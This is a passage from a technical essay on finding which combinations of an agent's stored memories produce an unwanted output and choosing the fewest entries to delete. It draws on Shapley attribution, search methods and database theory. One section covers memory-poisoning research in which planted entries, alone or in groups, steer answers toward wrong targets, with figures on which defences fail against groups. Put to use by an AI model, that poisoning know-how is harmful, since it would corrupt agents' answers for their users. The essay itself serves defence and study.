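*MaxShapley* replaces removal tests with a model that scores each source from 0 to 1 on how well it supports each key point in the answer. Only the best score for a point counts, as described earlier. Scoring takes one call per source for each key point, so 50 entries and four key points need 200 calls, each reading only one entry. The Shapley values are then calculated from the scores by arithmetic. Suppose the key point is that the town hall dates from 1874, and B supports it with a score of 1, C with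 0.7 and A with 0. B and C share the first 0.7 equally and B alone gets the remaining 0.3, so B gets 0.65, C gets 0.35 and A gets nothing.

*MaxShapley* was tested on 295 questions from three benchmarks, with six sources for each question. On MuSiQue, using GPT-4.1 nano, it used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values, while Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as *MaxShapley* for similar quality. The sources *MaxShapley* ranked highest overlapped well with those that two annotators had marked as relevant (0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

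MuSiQue questions need facts from several documents, but a method that credits only the best single source for each key point can still get this result because the model divides its reasoning into points that one source can support. For example, one question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film. The model divides the reasoning into two points, that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol.

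This turns an AND into a sum. If the answer about the archive box splits into "the code is the founding year" and "the town hall dates from 1874", A gets 1/2, and B and C get 1/4 each if they support the year equally well. The method finds the right entries, but its value function counts A alone as half a success, even though A alone cannot open the box. A key point that no single source supports still gets no credit, as in the earlier example. The paper's suggested extension gives more credit when several sources confirm the same point, but it does not help here because it applies only to sources that support the point individually.

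*MaxShapley* is meant for paying publishers, which does not require correctly predicting what happens after a deletion. For removal, the method is better used as a first pass to suggest entries to test. Even then, it can miss an entry that influenced the model without supporting its output.

Grouping similar documents also reduces computation. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's Cluster Shapley method extracts the information in each document about the question, embeds it, and clusters documents whose embeddings are close. It then computes exact Shapley values, treating each cluster as a single player, and divides each cluster's value equally among its members. In one example, eight reviews formed six clusters, which cut the number of subsets from 255 to 63.

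Across 48 questions about 24 products, coarse clusters needed 2% of the subsets and gave values off by 26% on average. Finer clusters needed 60% and were off by 12%. With few subsets, clustering had an average error of about 0.2, compared with more than 0.4 for Kernel SHAP and two methods that sample orders of arrival. The average Shapley value was 1.08. Clustering lost its advantage at around 150 subsets, when most clusters held only one review.

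Clustering changes the scores even when the documents in a cluster are perfect substitutes. If B and C form one cluster in the archive case, A and the cluster each get 1/2, so B and C get 1/4 each instead of 1/6, and A gets 1/2 instead of 2/3. But clustering helps find what to remove. Removing either A or the cluster stops the output, so three calls, including one for the full context, are enough to find both minimal breaking sets.

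Similar texts can have different effects. The note about the code (A) and the notice against giving it out (F) are both about the archive box, so they could end up in one cluster, and removing them together would hide that F suppresses the output. A and B could also end up together, since both mention the town hall's founding. That cluster would be sufficient by itself, so the experimenter would not see that neither entry is sufficient without the other. Testing the members of any important cluster separately would reveal both mistakes.

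### Noise and false alarms

The call counts so far are based on one call per subset. That is reasonable for SPEX and ProxySPEX, which mostly use log-probabilities or classifier scores, but estimating a pass rate takes repeated runs on each subset.

The second difference for a pair combines four pass rates. If each rate is near one half and comes from m runs, it has a variance of 0.25/m, so the second difference has a variance of 1/m and a standard error of 1/√m. A difference of 0.2 equals two standard errors when m is 100, which means 400 runs for one pair. Even then, if the true difference is 0.2, the measured difference will fall below the two-standard-error threshold about half the time. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 four times out of five takes about 200 runs in each condition.

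Joint effects on rare outputs take fewer runs to detect. If the output appears in 20% of runs with both entries and never appears with only one entry or none, about 16 runs per condition are enough to put the joint effect the same two standard errors above zero.

Testing all 1,225 pairs among 50 entries requires 1,276 conditions: the full context, 50 with one entry removed, and 1,225 with two removed. At 100 runs each, that is 127,600 calls, or about $1,600 at the GPT-4o price used above. Random subsets need far fewer calls. If a coin toss decides whether each entry is present in each call, 400 calls give every pair about 100 runs in each of its four conditions. But this estimates the pair's average joint effect over contexts missing about half their entries (the Banzhaf interaction index), which can differ greatly from the effect in the context the system uses.

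Either way, testing so many pairs produces false positives. If no pair has a joint effect and the experimenter accepts results at the 5% level, about 61 of the 1,225 pairs will look significant by chance. That number can vary widely when all the tests share one measurement of the full context, because an error in that measurement shifts every second difference in the same direction. Running that one condition 1,000 times instead of 100 adds relatively few runs and largely removes this extra variation.

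A stricter threshold, dividing the 5% by the number of tests, would make even one false alarm unlikely. A difference would then have to reach about 4.1 standard errors to pass, so the experimenter would need about 420 runs per condition, or more than half a million calls. The experimenter can use fewer calls by screening at 100 runs per condition and repeating the test, with fresh runs, only for the pairs that pass. Retesting 61 false alarms takes at most about 11,000 more calls, and about three of them would pass again.

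The fresh runs must include new answers as well as new marks. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that writing the summary caused about 53% of the variance in their scores and judging it about 47%. Averaging four judgements of the same summary therefore removes only about a third of the total variance. (They then stored one score per subset and used it for every method they compared, so their error figures for clustering leave this noise out.)

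Some scoring errors stay the same however many times the judge runs. *MaxShapley* describes two answers that say the same thing about a writer in slightly different words. The judging model gave one of them 0.3 and the other 1.0, with no variation over ten runs. The higher-scoring answer came from the same four relevant sources as the other, plus an irrelevant one. Comparing the two scores would credit the irrelevant source with an effect of 0.7, and only new answers or a different judge could expose the mistake.

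## Joint effects in a working memory store

Deleting an entry from a store changes every later context that would have included it. The store's maintainer therefore has to consider more than the entries that contributed to one output, including what the agent can still do with the remaining entries across all the requests it may receive.

### From one output to a capability

A capability is a success rate over a set of tasks. For a store M it is

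capability(M) = the average over tasks t of vₜ(R(M, t))

where R(M, t) is the set of entries that the retriever puts in the context for task t, and vₜ is the model's pass rate on that task with those entries. Du writes an agent's actions in the same nested form, with the model acting on whatever the retriever reads from the store. The number belongs to one store, one retriever and one model, and a change to any of the three can alter it.

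A combination of memories can determine whether the agent passes one task while barely changing its average pass rate across all tasks. Suppose the request for the archive code is one of 1,000 tasks. Deleting the note (A) lowers the pass rate on that task from 1 to 0, but lowers the capability by only 0.001. If the agent succeeds on about 60% of tasks drawn at random, an experimenter would need nearly two million runs with each version of the store for a drop of that size to equal two standard errors. Running the archive code task a few times with each version would be enough to detect the change.

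Something similar may have happened in the coding runs that Xu and colleagues examined. Agents using each of the four memory configurations had solve rates within 0.4 percentage points of an agent with no memory, a smaller difference than that between the no-memory agent's own runs. Yet in individual runs the judge found some entries that helped the agent and others that misled it.

Averaging over tasks can also cancel joint effects. Suppose two questions about the history page (B) and the plaque report (C) are equally common. The first is when the town hall was founded. Either entry is enough to answer it, so the joint surplus is −1. The second is whether the page and the plaque give the same year. Answering it requires both entries, so the joint surplus is 1. On average, each entry alone is worth 0.5 and the pair is worth 1, so the joint surplus is 0, as if each entry contributed separately.

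*MemLens* (2026) defines an entry's Shapley value for one task at a time, while Behnam averages v over all queries before computing it. Averaging is reasonable for deciding which entries to keep in a store. For a hazardous output, though, the set of tasks should contain only the request for that output, in the many wordings somebody might use.

### Two ways to take an entry away

To measure an entry's influence on one output, the experimenter removes it from the context and leaves its slot empty. Deleting the entry from the store, by contrast, lets the retriever fill the slot with another entry. Suppose the retriever has two slots and ranks the entries A, B, C, D for the code request, where D lists the canteen's hours.

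| Change | Entries in the context | Does the model give the code? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | yes |
| Remove B from the context | A | no |
| Delete B from the store | A, C | yes |
| Delete B and C from the store | A, D | no |
| Delete A from the store | B, C | no |

In the context, A and B form a pure AND, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. Deleting B fails because it brings in C, which contains the same year, even though the scores imply that deleting either A or B should work. C was not in the original context, so no attribution of the original answer could have revealed this problem.

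When slots are limited, deleting a page can also enable an output instead of preventing it. Suppose the retriever ranks the two pages about the town hall first, in the order B, C, A, D. The context then holds B and C, and the model can't give the code. If somebody deletes B as outdated, A takes its slot and the model gives the code. B had prevented the output only by occupying a slot. It contains no instruction to withhold anything, and the model would still give the code if A, B and C were all in the context.

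The breaking sets can be derived from the minimal sufficient sets only if extra entries never suppress the output. This condition can hold for the model but fail for the store, because the store has a fixed number of slots and any entry can keep another out.

An experimenter freezes the retrieved set to attribute an answer, but has to rerun the retriever on the reduced store to test whether a deletion works. With a plain retriever that returns the top k entries, deleting an entry changes a task's context only if the retriever had selected that entry. The experimenter can therefore rerun the retriever for every task, which takes little compute, and call the model only for the tasks whose context has changed.

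### Which entries arrive together

Entries can work in combination only when they are in the context together, and how often this happens can't be determined from how often each is retrieved. If A and B each reach the context for 60% of the ways of asking for the code, both could be there for anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. The number of slots also matters, since two slots cannot hold a combination of three entries. An agent that searches several times during a task has more chances to combine A and B, because they can come from different searches as long as both remain in the context.

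Entries that always arrive together pose a different problem. If every context with A also contains B, the retrieval log looks the same whether the model needs both, can use either, or uses only A. Behnam shows that such a log can determine at most the sum of the two values, and proposes LEDGER, a method that treats them as one entry. This is enough for deciding whether to keep or delete both, but anyone who wants to delete only one has to separate them in an experiment.

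Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 memory benchmarks and found that their logs did not determine the value of any entry. The proposed remedy is to vary how many entries the system returns and to give some slots to relevant entries that it has seldom retrieved. On a shared store built from HotpotQA, this raised the proportion of entries with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on that store and rose by 2.7 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations.

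Many stores also link entries to one another, so a system can retrieve an entry that doesn't resemble the question. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five open-source memory systems, whose designs include linked notes, a graph of people and things, and lists of extracted facts. For each session, the paper counts both the direct search results and anything the system adds by following links as retrieved.

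An entry can matter only because it links to another, and tests on the context can't detect this. Suppose the search for the code returns only A, which links to a list of the town's old buildings (H). H gives no dates but links to B. Removing H from the context changes nothing, because A and B are still there, so its leave-one-out score is 0. Deleting H from the store breaks the route to B, and the model can't give the code. This is the reverse of the earlier case, in which B scored 1 in the context but deleting it from the store had no effect. Cutting the link from A to H would also stop the output without deleting any entry, at least until a differently worded question led the search directly to B.

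### Entries written from other entries

Agents write new entries from old ones as they work. In a run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 derived entries from 2,795 conversation turns. The system shows the language model new messages beside related stored entries, and the model writes facts, updates and summaries. Text from one entry can therefore pass into another without the store recording the transfer.

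When an agent saves a summary, a single entry can become enough to reveal what previously took several. Suppose the agent answers the request for the code once and saves a note that the code is 1874, which is entry G from the earlier counterpart to the archive case. The minimal sufficient sets are now {G}, {A, B} and {A, C}, and the minimal breaking sets are {A, G} and {B, C, G}. Deleting A alone was enough before G was saved, but now the agent can still get the code from G. A reviewer who reads entries one at a time is more likely to spot the problem than before, because G states the code. But anyone who relies on an attribution made before G existed will leave G in place.

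Several studies confirm that copies of a stored memory outlast the original. *MemoryDojo* traces unwanted content through later sessions and distinguishes persistence, in which the system retrieves the entries first written, from propagation, in which later sessions write the content into new entries or rewrite old ones to include it. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record from a running agent did not remove the information, which survived in the agent's summary, plan and cache. Deleted text can also remain on disk. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory layer, copies the text of a deleted entry into a history table.

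A system can record which entries each summary came from and follow those records when deleting. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) does this with reference counts, so that a summary of several entries need not disappear when one of them does. Reference counting suits a summary of independent facts, but it is risky for a joint cause. If G came from A and B, its count is two. Deleting B reduces the count to one, and if the system does nothing else, G remains and still contains the whole code. Rewriting G from A alone would remove the year.

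Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested how well six current memory systems, run with three language models, handle such requests. Their benchmark has 50 long dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something. One of the six kinds of request concerns a fact that the user never stated but that follows from two or more stored ones. No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most satisfied none. The systems either left information that simple probing could recover or deleted much more than the user had asked. For inferred facts the standard was lenient in one respect, since the benchmark checks only that the conclusion is gone, not whether the facts behind it survive.

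### What the model already knows

Some of the information a combination needs may be outside the store. A model that learned the founding year in training can give the code from A alone. The Shapley values are then 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and A has no interaction with either of them.

We can treat the model's knowledge as another member of the combination, W, which is not a listed entry and cannot be deleted. The minimal sufficient sets are then {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, W}. If W could be absent, it would share the credit as a third source of the year, and A would get 3/4 and each source 1/12. Because W is always present, experiments on the context measure only what the entries add to it. If the model recalls the year in only 30% of runs, A alone succeeds in 30%, A and B together succeed every time, and the joint surplus falls from 1 to 0.7.

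Tools can fill the same role. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that an agent may recover deleted information through searches, databases or links saved from earlier work. If the town's website gives the founding year, an agent with web access doesn't need B or C either. The operator can block a tool, unlike the weights.

In a July 2026 study, Trinh and colleagues deliberately put knowledge into the weights of three open models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen3, by training each one further on a collection of documents about computer security. They then built 1,987 multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from documents not used in this training. They used four attribution methods, including ContextCite and a fast approximation of leave-one-out, to rank the passages for each model before and after the training.

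The rankings changed a great deal. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. For three of the methods, the scores also drifted down after training, as one would expect if the models now relied on the passages less. Training changes more about a model than the information it stores, so some of the disagreement may have other causes.

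Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to identify passages that repeated something the model had learned. They used labelling rules like the one described earlier, which treat a low score as a sign that the weights already cover a passage. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Their tests before the extra training suggest that redundancy was common. For the two Qwen models, the three passages that one method ranked highest gave 86% and 100% of the improvement in accuracy that all six gave. Removing those three still left 51% and 56% of it.

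Trinh and colleagues regard the unstable rankings as a fault, because a passage that supports an answer supports it whatever the model has learned. That is a fair complaint if the purpose is to check citations, but for removal the score should change, because deleting B achieves nothing once the model knows the year. A method that still gave B a high score would mislead anyone who relied on it. Trinh and colleagues describe an attribution score as a property of "the context-model pair", which fits both purposes.

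A model upgrade can therefore invalidate old attributions. Suppose an operator stopped the archive output by deleting B and C, and left A because other tasks use it. A new model that knows the founding year will give the code from A alone, even though the store has not changed since. Deleting A would have prevented this. A new model may also combine entries that its predecessor failed to connect, and a new embedding model can put entries in the same context for the first time. Differences between models can also affect MemLens, which saves calls by computing values with a separate proxy model. If the proxy and the main model know different things, the values describe the proxy rather than the main model.

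For each output of concern, an operator can check with few calls whether the new model produces it from fewer entries than before. The operator runs the model once with an empty context, once with each remaining related entry alone, and several times with whatever the retriever now delivers. If fewer entries are enough, the old breaking sets need retesting.

### Measuring groups that the experimenters planted

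*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement of joint effects in memory stores. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases in which planted entries steer a later answer towards a wrong target. A single entry is enough in 353 cases, and several are needed together in 253. The other 621 involve an entry that matters only for certain later requests. The paper tests ten models with three kinds of store and, in the main runs, three retrieval slots.

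Without any defence, the planted entries corrupted 45% of answers in the single-entry cases and 52% in the multi-entry cases. The multi-entry rate ranged from 43% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60% for GPT-5, which is consistent with a capability depending on the model as well as the store. All ten models now have successors, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

To measure influence, Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from the retrieved context and asked the model again. They scored each answer by how closely its words matched the wrong target, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a pair of entries i and j they also computed an interaction signal:

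Ω = (leave-one-out score of i) + (leave-one-out score of j) − (effect of removing both)

This quantity is the second difference at the full context (the external index), and it equals v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without both), where N is the full context. A positive value suggests joint necessity.

In the multi-entry cases, removing the whole group lowered the score by 0.478 on average, and the interaction signal was 0.176. If both averages cover the same pairs, the effects of the two single removals must add up to 0.478 + 0.176 = 0.654, an average of 0.327 each. Removing one entry therefore had, on average, about two thirds of the effect of removing both. The table compares this with simpler patterns that have the same group effect.

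| Pattern | Effect of removing one | Interaction signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pure joint necessity | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Separate contributions | 0.239 | 0 |
| Pure redundancy | 0 | −0.478 |
| Measured average | about 0.327 | 0.176 |

The measured average lies between the values expected from separate contributions and from pure joint necessity. It may mix cases of both kinds, or the word-matching score may give intermediate values to all-or-nothing cases. Gao and colleagues justify the pair measure by saying that removing single entries is insufficient when no entry looks harmful in isolation. This conflates the two readings of "no single entry matters alone", and their averages imply that single removals had a substantial effect.

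The group effect is also larger than the 0.266 measured in the single-entry cases, because there were more corrupted answers for the removal to correct. Among the runs in which the planted entries had reached the context, 86% of the multi-entry answers were corrupted before the removal, compared with 37% of the single-entry ones. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean that groups influence the model more strongly.

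Of the corrupted answers in the multi-entry cases, 88.9% became clean after the experimenters removed the group, compared with 95.7% for single entries. Most of the remaining 11.1% became mixed or unclear and were no longer wrong in the planted way. After removal, 1.8% of all multi-entry answers were still corrupted, which is at most about 2% of those that had been corrupted before. Joint removal therefore stopped the planted error more often than the 88.9% figure suggests.

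Gao and colleagues then deleted the groups from the store and let the retriever refill the slots, and 90.5% of the corrupted answers became clean. This agrees with the first experiment, which is reassuring about the method, but deletion had little chance to fail in these cases. Each case lists every planted entry, which would include a spare like C, and the experimenters deleted the whole list, including any notes the store had derived from those entries.

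The main obstacle for a group of planted entries was being retrieved together. In tests of defences that check entries before storing them, 38.59% of the multi-entry runs had all the planted entries in the store but not all of them in the context. When the whole group was in the context, it influenced the answer in 83.6% of runs. Raising k, the number of slots, increased corruption most sharply in the multi-entry cases, with the steepest rise starting at about two slots. Accuracy without planted entries hardly changed once there was at least one slot, so a larger k was not just making the models worse in general.

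The retriever mattered as much as the number of slots. In a further test with GPT-5, mem0 and 500 stored records, multi-entry groups corrupted 8% of answers when the retriever used embeddings alone and 41% when it also matched keywords. The model, the number of slots and the planted entries were the same.

The table gives the share of corrupted answers under each defence, averaged over the ten models. It shows why it matters whether a cause is single or joint.

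| Defence | Single-entry cases | Multi-entry cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% |
| Judge model before storing | 12.1% | 22.4% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and source weighting | 3.9% | 11.6% |

A check that reads one record at a time catches most single entries but leaves many groups intact. Source weighting, which lowers the rank of entries from less trusted sources, has almost no effect on single entries but is the best individual defence against groups. This is probably because a single entry works as long as it stays in one of the three slots, whereas a group fails as soon as one member drops out. Many benchmark cases are variants of one another, but the ordering stays the same when each family of variants counts once. Source weighting then leaves 13% of multi-entry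 answers corrupted (95% interval 9% to 18%), compared with 23% (18% to 28%) for the consistency check.

These defences kept accuracy on clean tasks within about a percentage point of the undefended 94.4%, but those tasks needed only trusted background entries, which the defences largely leave alone. In a separate test where the answer depended on a legitimate new entry, a rule that rejected every new entry reduced accuracy to 2.2%. Any accuracy lost to a milder defence would appear in tasks of that kind. Source weighting is also likely to break up useful combinations of entries in the same way as harmful ones.

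The benchmark can't show how often an investigator would find a group without knowing its members. Gao and colleagues knew which entries to remove and computed the interaction signal for those entries. Finding an unknown pair among 500 records would mean considering 124,750 pairs, and the results include no false-alarm rate for pairs that nobody planted. Even with the groups known, the removal tests took about 11 days on four A100 processors, compared with about 3 days for the benchmark itself.

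The cases also don't represent the combinations that form by accident in an ordinary store. Reviewers kept a multi-entry case only if its entries worked together as intended, and they sent many back for revision because the entries did not. An accidental group may have more entries, share some of them with another group, or contain several copies of the same fact. The agent may also need its entries for other work, and there is no list of which entries belong to the group.

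## Finding the responsible sets and breaking them all

When we don't know which entries are behind an unwanted output, scoring every entry and deleting the highest-scoring ones can fail to stop that output, even when the scores are exact.

### Why deleting the top scorers can fail

Suppose the model can work out the archive code in two ways. As before, A is the note that the code is the town hall's founding year, and B is the page that gives the year. C, D and E are new entries in this section. C is the note that the code is the two numbers on the caretaker's badge written side by side, D gives the first number as 18, and E gives the second as 74. The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D, E}.

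Leave-one-out gives every entry 0, because removing any one entry leaves one route intact. The Shapley value of A is the chance that B comes before A in a random order (1/2), minus the chance that all four other entries do (1/5), since C, D and E would then have given the code already. A therefore gets 0.3, as does B. By the same reasoning, C, D and E each get 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.133.

| Entries deleted | Credit removed | Does the model still give the code? |
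|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | yes, from C, D and E |
| A and C | 43% | no |
| C and D | 27% | yes, from A and B |

Removing any one of six of the ten possible pairs stops the output, so removing two entries at random would work 60% of the time, while removing the two with the highest scores always fails.

Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019) work through a larger case of the same form in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*. Their database lists the links of a small network, and the query tests whether any route leads from one point to another. There are three routes, with one, two and three links. The link in the shortest route has a Shapley value of 35/60, each link in the middle route has 8/60, and each link in the longest has 3/60. Deleting the three links with the highest values removes 85% of the credit but leaves the longest route intact, whereas deleting one link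 from each route would close all three.

The mistake is to keep using scores computed on the full context after the first deletion has changed it. Once A is deleted, B's score is zero and the scores of C, D and E rise to 1/3 each. Someone who rescored after each deletion would delete A, then one of C, D and E, and stop. If v has already been recorded for all 32 subsets, rescoring takes no further model calls.

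Pair scores identify the two routes without any rescoring. The Shapley interaction index is 3/4 for AB, 1/4 for each of the three pairs among C, D and E, and −1/4 for each of the six mixed pairs, such as AC. Scores are positive for entries on the same route and negative for entries on different routes, so grouping the entries by their positive scores gives {A, B} and {C, D, E}. Deleting one entry from each group stops the output.

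The signs are only a guide, though. In the original archive case, the note has a positive score with each of the two sources of the year, so grouping by sign would merge two sufficient sets into one. In the earlier example where any two of three notes give the code, every pair scores 0. Checking a proposed group takes only a few calls to the model, one with the whole group and one with each member left out in turn.

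### Dropping one entry at a time

An investigator can also search for a sufficient set without scoring anything. They start with the full context and remove one entry. If the output still occurs, they leave that entry out permanently; otherwise, they put it back. Then they try the next entry.

| Entry dropped | Entries present | Code? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | yes | leave A out |
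| B | C, D, E | yes | leave B out |
| C | D, E | no | restore C |
| D | C, E | no | restore D |
| E | C, D | no | restore E |

The search ends with {C, D, E} after five calls. Trying the entries from E to A instead gives {A, B}. The order matters because the search discards entries it tries early, while others can still replace them, so an investigator who suspects particular entries should try dropping them last.

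The search takes n calls for n entries, plus one to confirm that the full context produces the output. This assumes that adding entries never suppresses the output, so an entry that the search restored stays necessary as the context shrinks.

The search works well for large combinations, which random subsets almost never contain. In the earlier estimate, identifying a ten-way AND among 50 entries took about 6,000 coin-toss draws. Dropping entries one at a time takes 51 calls, because the search starts from a context that holds all ten members. However, it finds only one sufficient set and doesn't show whether there are others.

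If entries can suppress the output, one pass may not remove every unnecessary entry. Suppose the context holds a note G that states the code, the notice F against giving it out, and a later permission that cancels F. Dropping the permission first stops the output, so the search restores the permission. The search then drops F, which makes the permission unnecessary, but it doesn't test the permission again. A second pass would drop it.

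Even repeated passes guarantee only that no single remaining entry can be removed without losing the output. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) calls a selection of sentences minimal if it meets this condition, and strictly minimal if no smaller selection from it gives an equivalent answer. The paper treats the two definitions as equivalent under an assumption it describes as commonly observed for language models. The definitions must agree if extra entries never suppress the output.

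They can differ otherwise. Suppose G gives the code as 1874, a second note says the code has since gone up by ten, and a third says it has since gone down by ten. The answer is 1874 with all three notes and also with G alone, but removing any one of the three loses that answer.

### Searching by halves

One call per entry is wasteful when the context is long and the sufficient set is small. Delta debugging, which programmers use to find the part of a long input that causes a crash, starts with large blocks instead. Applied to entries, it splits the context in two and tests each half. If one half is enough, it discards the other and repeats the search on the remaining half. If neither is enough, it splits the entries into smaller blocks, tests each block alone and the context without each block, and continues down to single entries.

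Searching by halves is slower when several memories are jointly necessary, because a half is useful only if it contains every member of a sufficient set. For a five-way AND in a long context, all five members fall in the same half only about one time in 16.

QuickXplain, from research on constraint solving, avoids this problem by keeping one half in place while it searches the other. In the five-entry case, it might first set C, D and E aside and test A with B. That pair is enough, so one call eliminates three entries. It then tests A and B separately, finds that neither is enough, and returns {A, B} after three calls.

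If the set it finds has k members, QuickXplain needs at most about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k calls, where n is the number of entries. For three members among 1,000 entries, that is about 56 calls, compared with 1,000 for the search that makes one call per entry. For ten members among 50 entries, the limit is about 66 calls, so the one-call-per-entry search is the better choice because it needs only 50. These counts again assume that extra entries never suppress the output.

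### Removing sources and retaining them

RAGE, the tool by Rorseth and colleagues, searches sets of sources in order of size. Its top-down search looks for the smallest breaking set by removing single sources from the full context, then pairs, then triples, until the answer changes. Its bottom-up search finds the smallest sufficient set by starting from an empty context and adding single sources, then pairs, and so on, until the model's unaided answer changes to the target answer.

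Among sets of equal size, RAGE first tests those whose sources have the highest total relevance. The user can measure relevance by the retriever's scores or by the model's attention values, which are the weights it gives each part of the input. The search stops after a maximum number of tests.

If it measured relevance by Shapley values, the top-down search would need seven calls in the five-entry case. It would try the five single removals, then removing A and B together, which fails, and then removing a mixed pair, which succeeds.

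The two searches are slow in opposite cases. If ten entries are all necessary, the top-down search succeeds with its first removal, while the bottom-up search has to go through all 1,023 non-empty subsets. If the ten entries are copies of one another, the bottom-up search succeeds with the first subset it tries, and the top-down search has to go through all 1,023. An investigator who doesn't know which pattern applies can alternate between the two searches.

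Searching by size has the advantage of assuming nothing about suppression. In the example of the three notes about the code, the bottom-up search would test G alone before testing the three together. But RAGE decides whether an answer has changed by comparing the text, after converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and surrounding spaces, so an answer that still gives the code in different words would count as changed. For removal, the test should be whether the new answer contains the code.

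### Breaking every set

A breaking set must contain at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. Finding the smallest breaking set is the hitting-set problem in computer science.

An investigator can easily find one minimal breaking set by starting with an empty context and putting the entries back one at a time, leaving out any that restores the output. In the five-entry case, A goes back, B stays out because it would complete the code, C and D go back, and E stays out. {B, E} is therefore a minimal breaking set, found in five calls without identifying any sufficient set.

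But a minimal breaking set can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the store has one note about the code and eight sources for the founding year. If we restore the note first, all eight sources must stay out. If we restore any source before the note, only the note must stay out.

Finding the smallest breaking set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. A greedy method picks the entry that belongs to the most sets, crosses those sets off, and repeats. With m sets, it picks at most about 1 + ln m times as many entries as necessary. Buneman, Khanna and Tan cite a proof in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* that no fast method can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly than the logarithm, unless a widely held belief about hard problems is false.

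The greedy method can delete more entries than necessary, even when the list of sufficient sets is short. Suppose there are six sets. Note P belongs to the first three, note Q belongs to the last three, and page R belongs to two of P's sets and two of Q's. The sets share no other entries. The greedy method deletes R first, which breaks four sets, and then needs two more deletions to break the remaining two. It makes three deletions in total, although deleting only P and Q would have broken all six sets.

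For lists this short, a computer can simply try every combination. Obtaining the list is usually the larger obstacle. If any ten of 20 entries are enough for the output, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. An investigator can avoid listing them all with a loop:

1. Find one minimal sufficient set.
2. Choose the smallest selection of entries that includes a member of every set found so far.
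3. Take that selection out of the full context and test the rest.
4. If the output persists, search the remaining entries for another sufficient set and return to step 2.

In the five-entry case, the search from A to E finds {C, D, E}, so the investigator removes C. The model still gives the code, and a search of the other four entries finds {A, B}. Removing A as well leaves neither set complete, and the model stops giving the code. The process takes 12 calls, while testing every subset would take 32.

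If adding entries never suppresses the output, the loop ends with the smallest possible breaking set. Any breaking set must include at least one member of each responsible set found, so it can't be smaller than the smallest selection that does so.

The investigator must choose the full set of deletions again in each round. In the original archive case, the first search might find the note with the plaque report, and the investigator might remove the plaque report. The second search then finds the note with the history page. An investigator who only added to the earlier deletions might remove the history page too, losing both sources of the year. Since the note is the only item in both sets, the investigator can instead remove it and restore the plaque report. When the loop moves from the context to the store, each test must also rerun the retriever.

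### Letting an integer program choose

Butler and colleagues choose removals using the formula that ProxySPEX fits, rather than a list of sufficient sets. They look for the r inputs whose combined removal would change the formula's prediction most.

To answer this, they rewrite the formula in terms of dividends. For the five-entry case it is

v = [AB] + [CDE] − [ABCDE]

Each entry gets a variable that is 1 if the entry stays and 0 if it is removed. Each group also gets a variable, and constraints force it to be 1 exactly when all the group's members stay. The prediction is then a weighted sum of variables that are all 0 or 1, so standard software for integer programs can find the best choice. Butler and colleagues report that this takes negligible time compared with the model calls and the fitting.

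With two removals, the lowest possible prediction is 0, and only the six mixed pairs reach it. The best additive fit over coin-toss subsets gives A and B weights of 7/16 each and the other three 3/16 each, so choosing the two largest weights would remove A and B, which does not lower the prediction to 0. This kind of mistake may partly explain why ProxySPEX's choices changed the output more than LASSO's in the experiments described earlier.

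Butler and colleagues give a rise in the output the same weight as a fall. Someone who wants to stop an output should instead minimise the predicted output, starting with one removal and allowing more until the prediction is low enough.

They also used the program to choose which attention heads of a language model to switch off in the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier. There were 96 heads in each of three groups of layers, and they tested the pruned models on 111 questions not used in the fitting. At every level of pruning, the program's choices preserved more accuracy than LASSO's or the best of 5,000 random choices. So the choices made using the formula also worked in the real model, although the aim was to keep a capability rather than remove one.

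The program can break only the combinations in the formula, and a formula that fits well can still omit a large combination. The investigator therefore has to run the real model on the remaining memories, and can return to the loop if the model still produces the output.

### What database researchers have proved

Database researchers have studied the same deletion problem for systems whose rules they know exactly. A conjunctive query checks whether rows in a database's tables together meet several conditions. For example, it could look for a note that identifies a fact as the code and a page that states that fact. A minimal set of rows that yields an answer is a minimal sufficient set, which Buneman and colleagues call a witness.

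They classify queries by which of four operations each query uses. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition, projection keeps only some columns, union combines results, and join matches rows from different tables. The table gives their theorems on the smallest number of rows that must be deleted to remove one answer.

| Operations allowed | Form of the witnesses | Finding the smallest deletion |
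|---|---|---|
| selection, projection, union | one row each | polynomial time: delete every such row |
| selection, join | a single witness | polynomial time: delete any one of its rows |
| projection and join | possibly many, with several rows each | NP-hard, and as hard to approximate as set cover |
| join and union, with renaming of columns | possibly many, with several rows each | NP-hard, and as hard to approximate as set cover |

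Set cover is the hitting-set problem with elements and sets swapped, so the two are equally hard. The first row of the table corresponds to pure redundancy and the second to pure joint necessity. The problem becomes hard when redundancy and joint necessity mix, as in the five-entry case.

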